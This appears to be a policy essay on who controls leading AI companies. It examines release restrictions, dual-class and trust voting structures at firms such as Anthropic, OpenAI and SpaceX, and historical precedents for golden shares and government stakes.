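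The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That clause didn't protect Anthropic, because it limits only how officials may read that section. Another clause preserves departments' existing powers, and the Commerce Department relied on export law.

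The framework was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the companies at a White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. According to sources who spoke to Axios, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the developer must limit how many of its employees can use the model and must keep detailed logs. This would limit exclusive use inside the company, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. But the framework excludes open models, whose releases are the only ones that nobody can reverse. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* a day later that the administration was considering whether to include them.

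Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that smaller developers that don't know the rules may not join. The largest companies, however, can plan their releases around the rules.

### Whether restriction concentrates power

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work with the best models. He cites an Anthropic policy that could have secretly worsened a model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons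 with its own large supply of compute, though he concedes it could not match the budgets of the largest developers.

Gomes adds that restrictions push people towards foreign providers and unmonitored copies, citing chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because neither example shows what happens when a developer withholds the weights of a leading model.

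The June order supports the objection more directly. It applied to foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could legally keep using Mythos 5 after the public lost access. European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence settles this, and the order's secrecy makes it hard to rule out.

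People who favour restrictions for safety reasons can answer that the public can use a model widely without having its weights. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave the public most of a leading model's abilities but kept the weights, so it could fix the safeguards after Amazon's report. If it had published the weights, it could not have corrected the copies people already had. This is a good answer to concerns about misuse by outsiders, but Anthropic and the government still decide who gets the remaining abilities.

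Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules for AI, also calls the June interventions a de facto licensing scheme. But contrary to Konwinski, it concludes that Congress should pass mandatory standards with a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a model, so that penalties don't depend on politics. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in a statute.

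A statute could give developers reasons, deadlines and a right to appeal, but these offer little protection if the government itself has exclusive access. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An administration could then delay a model's release while its own agencies used it. To prevent that, the law would have to restrict what officials may do with a model during the review and let someone outside the executive branch check the logs.

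## Voting control inside companies

Whoever elects a company's board can replace the executives who decide whether to publish a model or rent out chips. At most of the leading AI companies, a few people have that power while owning far less than half of the shares. Economists have studied companies controlled this way for decades, but mainly to find out whether the arrangement is good for shareholders.

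### Dual-class shares and pyramids

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can hold a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the shares, if all other shares carry one vote. If the company also issues shares with no votes, the founder can keep control with an even smaller stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, pays its employees in non-voting shares, which don't dilute its founders' control.

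A pyramid of companies can separate control from ownership even when every share has one vote. Suppose someone owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. They choose A's board, which decides how A votes its shares in B, and B's board does the same with its shares in C. They therefore control C with only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, of its equity. If each company also had dual-class shares, with ten votes for each of the controlling holder's shares and one for each of the others, a stake of just over 9% at each level would be enough, and the person at the top could control C with less than 0.1% of its equity.

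The person at the top can also profit by moving money up the chain, which economists call tunnelling. If C overpays A by $100 million, that person loses $13 million through their indirect stake in C and gains $51 million through their stake in A. Someone who controls several AI companies could move chips, staff or access to models between them in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's charter leaves Musk free to run businesses that compete directly with it.

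### Studies of dual-class companies

*Extreme Governance*, by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010), lists American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Companies were worth more relative to their assets when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. This fits the theory that a claim on the profits gives insiders a reason to run the company well, while secure votes protect them if they run it badly.

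Founders choose their own share structures, so companies with dual-class shares may differ from others in other ways. To address this, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick used characteristics that predict dual-class shares but should not directly affect a company's value, such as whether it was named after a person. The resulting estimates were in the same direction but less precise.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, 2018) compares dual-class companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2015 with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they listed, but the premium disappeared within about six to nine years. The gap between the controlling shareholders' share of the votes and their share of the equity also tended to grow as companies aged.

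The early premium may reflect the companies' prospects rather than their share structure. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are desperate to buy in, so the most promising companies may be the most likely to have founders with extra votes. This explains the later decline less well, though investors may also have been too optimistic about these companies at first.

Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have also outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, whereas those with one class of shares have done 2.4 points worse than similar stocks. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. They don't contradict the life-cycle study, because three years is well within the period when dual-class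 companies do well. In 2025, 41% of American companies that listed had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

All of this evidence concerns value to shareholders. If a founder used an AI model to gain political influence and this raised the share price, that would count as a success in these studies.

### Who can outvote whom

| Company | Who elects most of the board | Their share of the equity | Who could outvote them |
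|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 14% | Nobody |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly 12% together | The other shareholders, if Page and Brin disagree |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Elon Musk | About half | Nobody |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | 26% in October 2025 | Two thirds of shareholders can remove directors but not choose new ones |
| Anthropic | The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | The founders and employees together can block one of the trust's four directors |

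Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes at Meta, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. In 2019, a proposal to end the company's dual-class structure failed even though about 83% of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported it. At Alphabet, Page and Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes, roughly a quarter each, so neither can control the company alone.

SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The new shares made up about 4% of the company and carried one vote each. The sale would have lowered Musk's share of the votes only from 85.1% to about 84.4%, based on the share counts in New Space Economy (2026).

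Holders of SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the directors by themselves, so Musk, who has 93.6% of that class, can choose most of the board whatever his share of the company's total vote. Class B shares become ordinary one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so he could sell nearly all of his shares, keep about 3% of the company and still choose most of the board, as long as the few other Class B holders didn't buy or receive more. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), investment fund overseers complained that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself.

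OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided on the timing, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its non-profit foundation appoints every director of the business through a special class of shares, which only the foundation's own board can decide to give up. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, but shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

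When OpenAI reorganised, the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director would have been hard to reach if the foundation opposed it. With the foundation's 26% voting against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have had to vote in favour. Microsoft, with about 27%, could have blocked the removal by siding with the foundation. The foundation would also choose the replacement. But each time OpenAI issues new shares to investors, the foundation's percentage shrinks, which makes it harder for the foundation to block a removal.

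The foundation and the business also have mostly the same directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, seven of whom also joined the board of the business in October 2025. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, warns that the power to hire and fire means little if the directors are mainly loyal to the business.

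### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 with five classes of shares. Public investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote however many other shares are issued, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their stake to about 2% of the company without changing their 50.1% of the vote.

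Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how the Class F share votes. If the founders can't form a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders would decide. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders have enough votes to elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. A merger would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block one.

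The trust could lose its board majority. When it fills one particular seat of its four, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the choice and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. If the employees also rejected the candidate, the trust would have three directors out of six. An earlier vacancy in one of the trust's seats had a similar effect in October 2026, when the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) on LessWrong. The agreement that governs the trust was still secret then.

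Some of the largest shareholders have no general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. They and other suppliers have some influence through contracts, for example over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Zinner found no evidence that they had used this influence to pressure the company.

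### Musk's pay at Tesla

Tesla, the electric car maker Musk also runs, has one vote per share. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes before making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics, and would otherwise prefer to build such products elsewhere. He held about 13% of the shares at the time. American stock exchanges don't let a listed company reduce existing shareholders' voting power by creating a class of shares with extra votes, so he needed more ordinary shares.

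In 2025 Tesla's board proposed to award Elon Musk up to 423.7 million shares, about 12% of the company, if Tesla met a series of targets. The shares would be worth about $1 trillion if Tesla's value reached $8.5 trillion. Musk told investors in October that he wasn't going to spend the money and wanted a "strong influence" over the robots Tesla was building. The award is consistent with that statement, because he can vote the shares once he meets a target, years before he can sell them. Major shareholder advisers opposed the plan, but it received more than 75% of the votes in November.

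Musk was already the world's richest person, and a smaller payment in cash would not have met his demand for voting power, though he may have cared about the money too. Shareholders were also voting under a threat, since he could devote his time to his other AI company, xAI. A one-vote-per-share rule therefore doesn't stop a founder from gaining control if shareholders think they can't do without the founder.

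Shares received as pay count as income, normally when they vest, which is when the recipient's right to keep them becomes final. At the top federal rate of 37%, the tax could force Musk to sell over a third of the shares unless he had other money to pay it. An income tax can therefore limit the voting power a founder earns as pay much better than the voting power the founder has held from the start.

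In *America Needs More Innovation, Not Expropriation*, the investor Joe Lonsdale argues that Tesla would never have become a world leader if Musk had lost control of it. Tesla may have needed Musk, but he ran it for years with far less than half of the votes, so its success is weak evidence that founders need a guaranteed majority.

### Expiry dates for extra votes

A sunset clause turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones after a fixed time or a specified event. Groupon, the discount website, ended its dual-class structure in 2016, five years after listing. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the main American exchanges to require new dual-class companies to convert their super-voting shares within seven years. The exchanges did not adopt the rule.

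Under a seven-year limit, Google's founders would have lost their extra votes in 2011 and Zuckerberg would have lost his in 2019. Musk would keep his until 2033. In the earlier example, the founder with 15 of 100 shares would drop from 63.8% of the votes to 15% when the seven years ended, a larger reduction than a 2% wealth tax would produce in a lifetime.

The timing fits the finding that the dual-class premium fades after six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, presented more direct evidence. His staff studied 157 companies that had listed with dual-class shares, 71 of them with sunset clauses. The two groups had similar valuations two years after listing, but after seven years or more the companies with permanent extra votes had significantly lower valuations. Founders who accept a sunset clause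 may be better managers, so the clause itself might not explain the difference.

The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object that any fixed date for ending a founder's voting control is arbitrary, and prefer clauses that depend on events such as the founder's departure. Anthropic's Class F share works this way, but the founders could keep it for decades. A fixed date is much harder to put off and gives officials little discretion, although a founder who sees it coming might rush a project or agree to a merger to stay in charge.

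Countries may hesitate to impose strict limits because they compete for listings. In 2021 Britain allowed dual-class companies into the top tier of its stock market, provided the extra votes expired after five years. In 2024 it dropped the time limit for founders and other individuals.

When extra votes expire, much of the power passes to fund managers. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies on average. These firms manage other people's savings and rarely challenge management. They also own shares in nearly every AI company, so a limit on founders' voting power could give the same three firms more influence over all of those companies.

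### Voting caps

A voting cap limits how many votes one shareholder can cast, however many shares they own. The 1791 charter of the first Bank of the United States gave larger shareholders fewer votes per share and capped each shareholder at 30 votes, which an investor reached with 200 shares.

Shareholders in Britain evaded a cap on voting power in the 1760s. The East India Company gave one vote to anyone with at least £500 of stock, however much they owned. Before contested elections, large shareholders lent friends £500 of stock each so that the friends could vote. Parliament responded in 1767 by requiring people to own the stock for six months before voting. An AI founder could similarly divide shares among relatives, trusts and loyal employees, and a regulator would have to decide which of them were independent of the founder.

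A cap also makes it harder for anyone else to remove management. With a 10% cap at Meta, Zuckerberg would lose his majority, but an investor who bought 40% of the company to replace him would also have only 10% of the votes. If the other shareholders were scattered, he might stay on as chief executive without controlling the votes. A 2007 study for the European Commission found that 44% of the 464 European companies it examined used at least one device that separated votes from ownership, such as a voting cap. The research it reviewed didn't settle whether these devices harmed performance, and the Commission dropped its plans to act.

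### The Public Utility Holding Company Act

The largest American attempt to dismantle pyramids came in 1935. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry, often through several layers of other companies. *Governing the Grid* (Phenomenal World, 2026) recounts that these pyramids shifted risk onto small investors and escaped state regulation, and that the biggest of them collapsed during the Depression.

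The Public Utility Holding Company Act limited each group to a single connected system of utilities, with some exceptions, and to two layers of holding companies above them. It also required the SEC to remove structures that distributed voting power unfairly among investors. The industry fought the bill hard, and Senate investigators found that utility companies had paid for thousands of telegrams to Congress, many signed with the names of people who had never agreed to send one.

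Holding companies complied partly by distributing their subsidiaries' shares to their own shareholders. In the pyramid example, B would give its 51% of C to B's shareholders, and A would pass its portion on to A's shareholders. The person at the top would end up with 13% of C's shares and votes. Flattening a pyramid therefore reduces a person's control to match their investment, whereas a founder who splits a dual-class company in two still controls both halves.

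The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. *The Great Pyramids of America* (2019), by Eugene Kandel and colleagues, traces American business groups of all kinds from 1926 to 1950. Large pyramids were common in the 1930s and had mostly disappeared by 1950. The paper links their decline to the 1935 Act and other New Deal reforms, including a tax on dividends that one company pays to another. Because these reforms came in the same period, the study can't isolate the Act's effect.

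The dividend tax still exists. If C pays a dividend to B today, B owes tax of about 7% on it, and A owes the same again when B passes the money on. But companies that pay no dividends avoid the tax, and SpaceX plans to pay none. The tax also doesn't apply between companies in the same group when the parent owns at least 80%.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave the SEC a lot of power, since it had to approve each utility group's reorganisation and judge what was unfair. The reorganisations took more than two decades, and the courts upheld the Act's main provisions. Congress repealed the Act in 2005. A similar law for AI could stop a founder from stacking one company on top of another, but it would have to address dual-class shares separately, because a founder with super-voting shares doesn't need a pyramid of companies to keep control.

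### The sale of zaibatsu shares

The zaibatsu were family-owned business groups that dominated the Japanese economy before 1945. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, accounted for about a quarter of the capital invested in Japanese companies. A family typically owned a holding company, which controlled a bank, a trading company and many manufacturers.

The American occupation authorities regarded the zaibatsu, Japan's family-controlled conglomerates, as supporters of Japanese militarism. From 1946 a new commission took the shares held by 83 holding companies and 56 members of the families. The owners received government bonds that they couldn't sell for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of their value. The commission sold the shares to the public, with priority for employees, and normally limited each buyer to 1% of a company. By 1949 individuals owned 69% of the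 shares in listed Japanese companies.

The zaibatsu families never recovered their control, but ownership didn't stay widely spread. Many new shareholders were poor and sold quickly. After the occupation ended in 1952, former zaibatsu companies bought shares in one another, partly to prevent takeovers, and formed looser alliances around their banks. Managers then ran these companies with little interference from outside shareholders.

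The economist Yishay Yafeh (1995) used the sales to study ownership because the occupiers had imposed them for reasons largely unrelated to each company's prospects. Companies that had more of their shares taken and resold were less profitable in the early 1950s. This suggests that large owners had been useful supervisors, but the authorities had also removed many senior executives, which could have reduced profits.

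The occupiers of Japan had powers that no democratic government would have in peacetime, and they still scaled back their plan to break up dominant companies. A 1947 law let them break up companies that were too dominant, and officials listed 325. But as the Cold War made Japan's recovery more important to the United States, they ordered changes at only 18.

### Control as a protection for safety

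Anthropic's founders defend their extra votes as a way to protect the company's mission from investors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the founders and the trust elect the whole board, investors who want revenue can't replace the directors for holding back a dangerous model.

OpenAI had a structure like this in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do so and answered to no shareholders. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.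 The episode still shows that people who control a company's staff and money can defeat a board with full legal control.

Founder control protects the founder's goals, which may not include safety. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider the public as well as its investors, but gave up that status in 2024 while Musk controlled it. A trust depends less on one person's wishes, but the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing its five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

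A legal duty can partly protect a company's mission regardless of who holds the votes. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt a model's release. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up its control. The agreement gives a state official considerable influence over a leading AI company. Elections and the need to go to court in a dispute limit that influence, but the attorney general could still threaten a lawsuit for political ends.

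The foundation also has a financial reason to prefer speed. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could affect the foundation's decisions about releasing models.

If the law instead required one vote per share, Anthropic's founders would have about 10% of the votes, and Amazon and Google would have 28% between them. Both companies supply Anthropic with compute, and Google also competes with it. A rule meant to spread power could therefore increase the influence of two of the largest owners of compute, unless it kept suppliers and competitors from voting.

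## Golden shares and government stakes

A government that distrusts a founder's voting control can acquire its own say in the company instead of giving other shareholders more power. It can hold a golden share, which carries a veto over specified decisions, or it can buy or accept ordinary shares. European governments have used golden shares since the 1980s. The United States got its first in 2025, and in 2026 President Trump was discussing government stakes in AI companies.

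### The US Steel agreement

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and US Steel issued a golden share to the government.

The US government's golden share in US Steel pays no dividends, and the government can't transfer it. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, the share lets the government appoint one independent director. US Steel also needs the government's consent to change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, move its legal home or its jobs abroad, or make a material acquisition of an American competitor.

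Other clauses go further in restricting how the company runs its business. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) reports that the company may not close, idle or sell its plant in Granite City, Illinois, before June 18, 2027, or any other American production site before June 18, 2035, apart from temporary stoppages and emergencies. It also can't cut or delay $10.8 billion of planned investment on its own, or drop its spot prices below 85% of their six-month average. The golden share itself never expires, even after the plant protections end.

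The charter names Donald J. Trump. While he is president, the company needs his written consent or that of someone he designates, and under any other president it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, which doesn't match the charter. Trump seems to see the share as his own. In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, he told the company, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". The letter delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and made another Commerce Department official the government's director.

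US Steel's charter treats a decision made without the required consent as void from the start, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. This works well for a merger, which a court can refuse to recognise. Voiding the decision would do little once an AI company had published a model's weights.

The government first used its new power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel told 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November, although the company would keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the chief executive by phone that Trump would use the golden share to prevent the shutdown. The company reversed its decision within days, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*. It is unclear whether Trump ever refused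 consent in writing, but it made little difference. In December the company said it would restart one of the plant's blast furnaces to meet demand, so Granite City may have been commercially viable even without the government's intervention.

The veto has also affected people who aren't party to the agreement. When the steelworkers' union negotiated a new contract in 2026, it already had some protection against jobs moving overseas, but the company could still move work to non-union plants in the United States. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, who called the share a "wild card" under a president with no firm commitment to unions. In November the union reached a tentative contract that included $4.5 billion of investment at its members' sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative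 agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It is unclear how much of that was due to the golden share.

### Britain's privatised companies

Margaret Thatcher's government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s. Ministers wanted to sell to the public without letting an unwelcome buyer take over an oil company or a defence manufacturer. A typical golden share had a face value of £1 and stopped anyone from holding more than 15% of the company without the government's consent.

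Ministers seldom used these shares to stop a deal. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in late 1987, the government said it would use its golden share to keep BP from controlling the board. It backed down a few months later, after BP made promises that included keeping a base in Glasgow. The government's golden share in Jaguar was due to expire at the end of 1990, but ministers gave it up in October 1989, when Ford and General Motors were both interested in the carmaker. Within days, Ford agreed to buy it. Ministers were firmer in 1996, when they said they would use a golden share to keep an American utility, Southern Company, from taking over the electricity generator National Power, and the takeover did not go ahead.

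The veto got ministers some promises and probably discouraged a few bids. It also protected the companies' managers, because a takeover is one of the few ways to remove them. At an AI company with a controlling founder, a veto over takeovers would add nothing to that protection, since nobody can take over the company without the founder's agreement. The government would need to list other decisions it could veto.

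### The European rulings

From 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down many golden shares because they could discourage investors from other EU countries, contrary to the rules on free movement of capital. One was the British government's share in BAA, the owner of Heathrow and other British airports. It limited any shareholder to 15% of the votes and required the government's consent before BAA sold certain airports.

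Britain argued that these were ordinary terms of company law, which private shareholders could have agreed among themselves. The court disagreed in 2003, and the government gave up the share. Ministers appear never to have refused consent under it, but the cap had kept bidders away. In 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA.

The Volkswagen case had a different result. A 1960 German law capped each shareholder's votes at 20% and let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board. It also required an 80% majority for major decisions, where other companies needed 75%. Lower Saxony held about 20% of the votes, just enough to block such a decision. In 2007 the court ruled against the cap and the appointment rights, and against the 80% rule in combination with the cap. Germany repealed the cap and the appointment rights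 but kept the 80% rule, and in 2013 the court accepted that this complied with its judgment.

Lower Saxony's veto helped stop Porsche from taking full control of Volkswagen. The sports car maker had bought just over half of Volkswagen's shares by early 2009 and hoped to control the company and its cash. It needed 80% of the votes to do so, and Lower Saxony refused to cooperate. Porsche had also borrowed heavily just before the financial crisis. Volkswagen ended up buying Porsche's car business instead.

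The court did allow some vetoes. In 2002 it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the energy minister could object only to decisions that threatened the country's gas supply, had to do so within weeks, and had to give reasons that a court could review. On the same day it rejected France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which let ministers block large share purchases without precise criteria.

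### China's special stakes

Chinese state investors have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of large internet companies. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000). It could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, who reportedly gets a say in strategy, investment and the choice of the person in charge of content. State investors made similar deals with a subsidiary of the social network Weibo in 2020 and one of Alibaba's in January 2023.

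No public record shows one of these directors casting a veto, and board minutes are not public, so the stakes' effect is very hard to measure. The Chinese government also had considerable power over companies without them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start, although the state had no golden share in it. In January 2023 Ant announced that its founder, Jack Ma, would give up control, in a change that cut his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. None of the 1% stakes changed voting power nearly as much. The stakes probably matter more for the information they give the government, because a director sees plans before the company acts on them.

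### The US stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for 9.9% of its shares, mostly using grants that Intel was already due to receive. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5% if Intel stopped owning a majority of its chip-manufacturing business, which gives Intel a reason to keep that majority.

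The voting agreement makes Intel's directors more secure. If every share votes and the government's 9.9% always supports the board, a challenger needs 55.5% of the remaining votes to reach 50% of the total. At a company with a controlling founder, a government stake with these terms would give the founder extra votes.

The terms don't capture all of the government's influence. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met Trump, the government became one of Intel's largest shareholders, and Tan kept his job. The stake has done very well as an investment, with Intel's shares up nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, though other chip stocks had also risen.

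### The talks with AI companies

Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part.

The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Sam Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5% as well, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary. OpenAI presented the stake as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI, for example by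 putting shares in Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July. Anthropic had separately supported giving people accounts that hold capital, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like an attempt to win favour with the administration. That was plausible, because the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its strongest models.

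As of early December 2026, there appears to be no agreement and no public voting terms for the proposed stake. Axios thought a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which was used for the Intel investment, would not cover AI developers.

### What 5% would change

In the earlier example, the company has 100 shares and the founder holds 15 with ten votes each. To give the government 5% of all shares by issuing new one-vote shares, the company would have to issue 5.26 of them. The founder would then have 150 of 240.26 votes.

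| Government's position | Founder's votes | Government's votes | Government's share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 63.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% in new ordinary shares | 62.4% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 10% in new ordinary shares | 60.9% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 39% in new ordinary shares | 50.0% | 21.7% | 39% |
| Golden share only | 63.8% | 0%, plus a veto | 0% |

The founder would keep a majority of the votes until the government owned about 39% of the company. If the shares came from the founder instead, they would carry one vote each after the transfer. Giving up 5 of the 15 shares would then leave the founder with 52.6% of the votes.

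At Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI, 5% would matter even less, because ordinary shareholders don't choose most of the directors at any of them.

A golden share doesn't need to include a right to profits, because it works by making certain decisions require its holder's consent. If the charter requires the government's consent to a merger, the company can't complete one without it, even if the founder and all the other shareholders vote in favor. But the holder can't force the company to do something that nobody inside it has proposed, such as renting chips to a rival or replacing the chief executive.

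An official who holds a golden share can often use its few vetoes to bargain for influence over many other decisions. If a merger is worth $10 billion to the company, the company should be willing to accept conditions that cost it almost that much in exchange for approval, including conditions that have nothing to do with mergers.

### The case for a golden share in AI companies

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah argues that the government should have a golden share in the leading AI developers. He starts from Bearer-Friend and Polcz's plan for companies to pay a tax in shares, and doubts that it would raise much money. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell its shares to get cash, and each sale would reduce its stake. He thinks the main benefit of such a plan is the chance to regulate the companies,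 but that an ordinary shareholder's limited voting rights are too weak for that.

The precedents Avi-Yonah cites are US Steel, British utilities and the older American practice of treating railways and power companies as public services. He adds that the government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies in May 2026, and he considers AI at least as great a security risk as quantum computing. His argument is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a veto can block decisions that a small stake can't affect.

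But he doesn't say which decisions the government could block, and the usefulness of a golden share depends mostly on that. A veto over selling the company, moving data centres abroad or changing who elects the board would be fairly easy to apply, because a company can't do these things secretly. A veto over how the company uses a model internally would work only if somebody told the government what the company was doing. A director appointed by the government might find out, and would then know the company's most sensitive work in detail.

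The government also can't simply copy the US Steel agreement for AI developers. Its leverage in that case came from a law on foreign investment, and most leading AI developers are American companies without a foreign buyer. Officials might have similar leverage when a foreign fund invests on terms that include a board seat or access to technology. Otherwise they would need a new law or the company's agreement.

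### The historical objection

The free-market think tank R Street argues that government stakes lead to stagnation and political interference. Its European examples include Deutsche Telekom and Airbus. The German government kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatising it in 1996, and the company protected its old copper network while other countries built faster broadband. After Airbus's A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule in 2006, French and German leaders argued over whose workers should lose their jobs.

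Renault is the most relevant of the three. A French law gave double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state, unless a company's shareholders opted out. Renault's board wanted to opt out and keep one vote per share. In April 2015 the government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%, and used the extra votes to defeat the proposal. With double votes, a 15% stake carries 26% of all votes if every other share has one vote.

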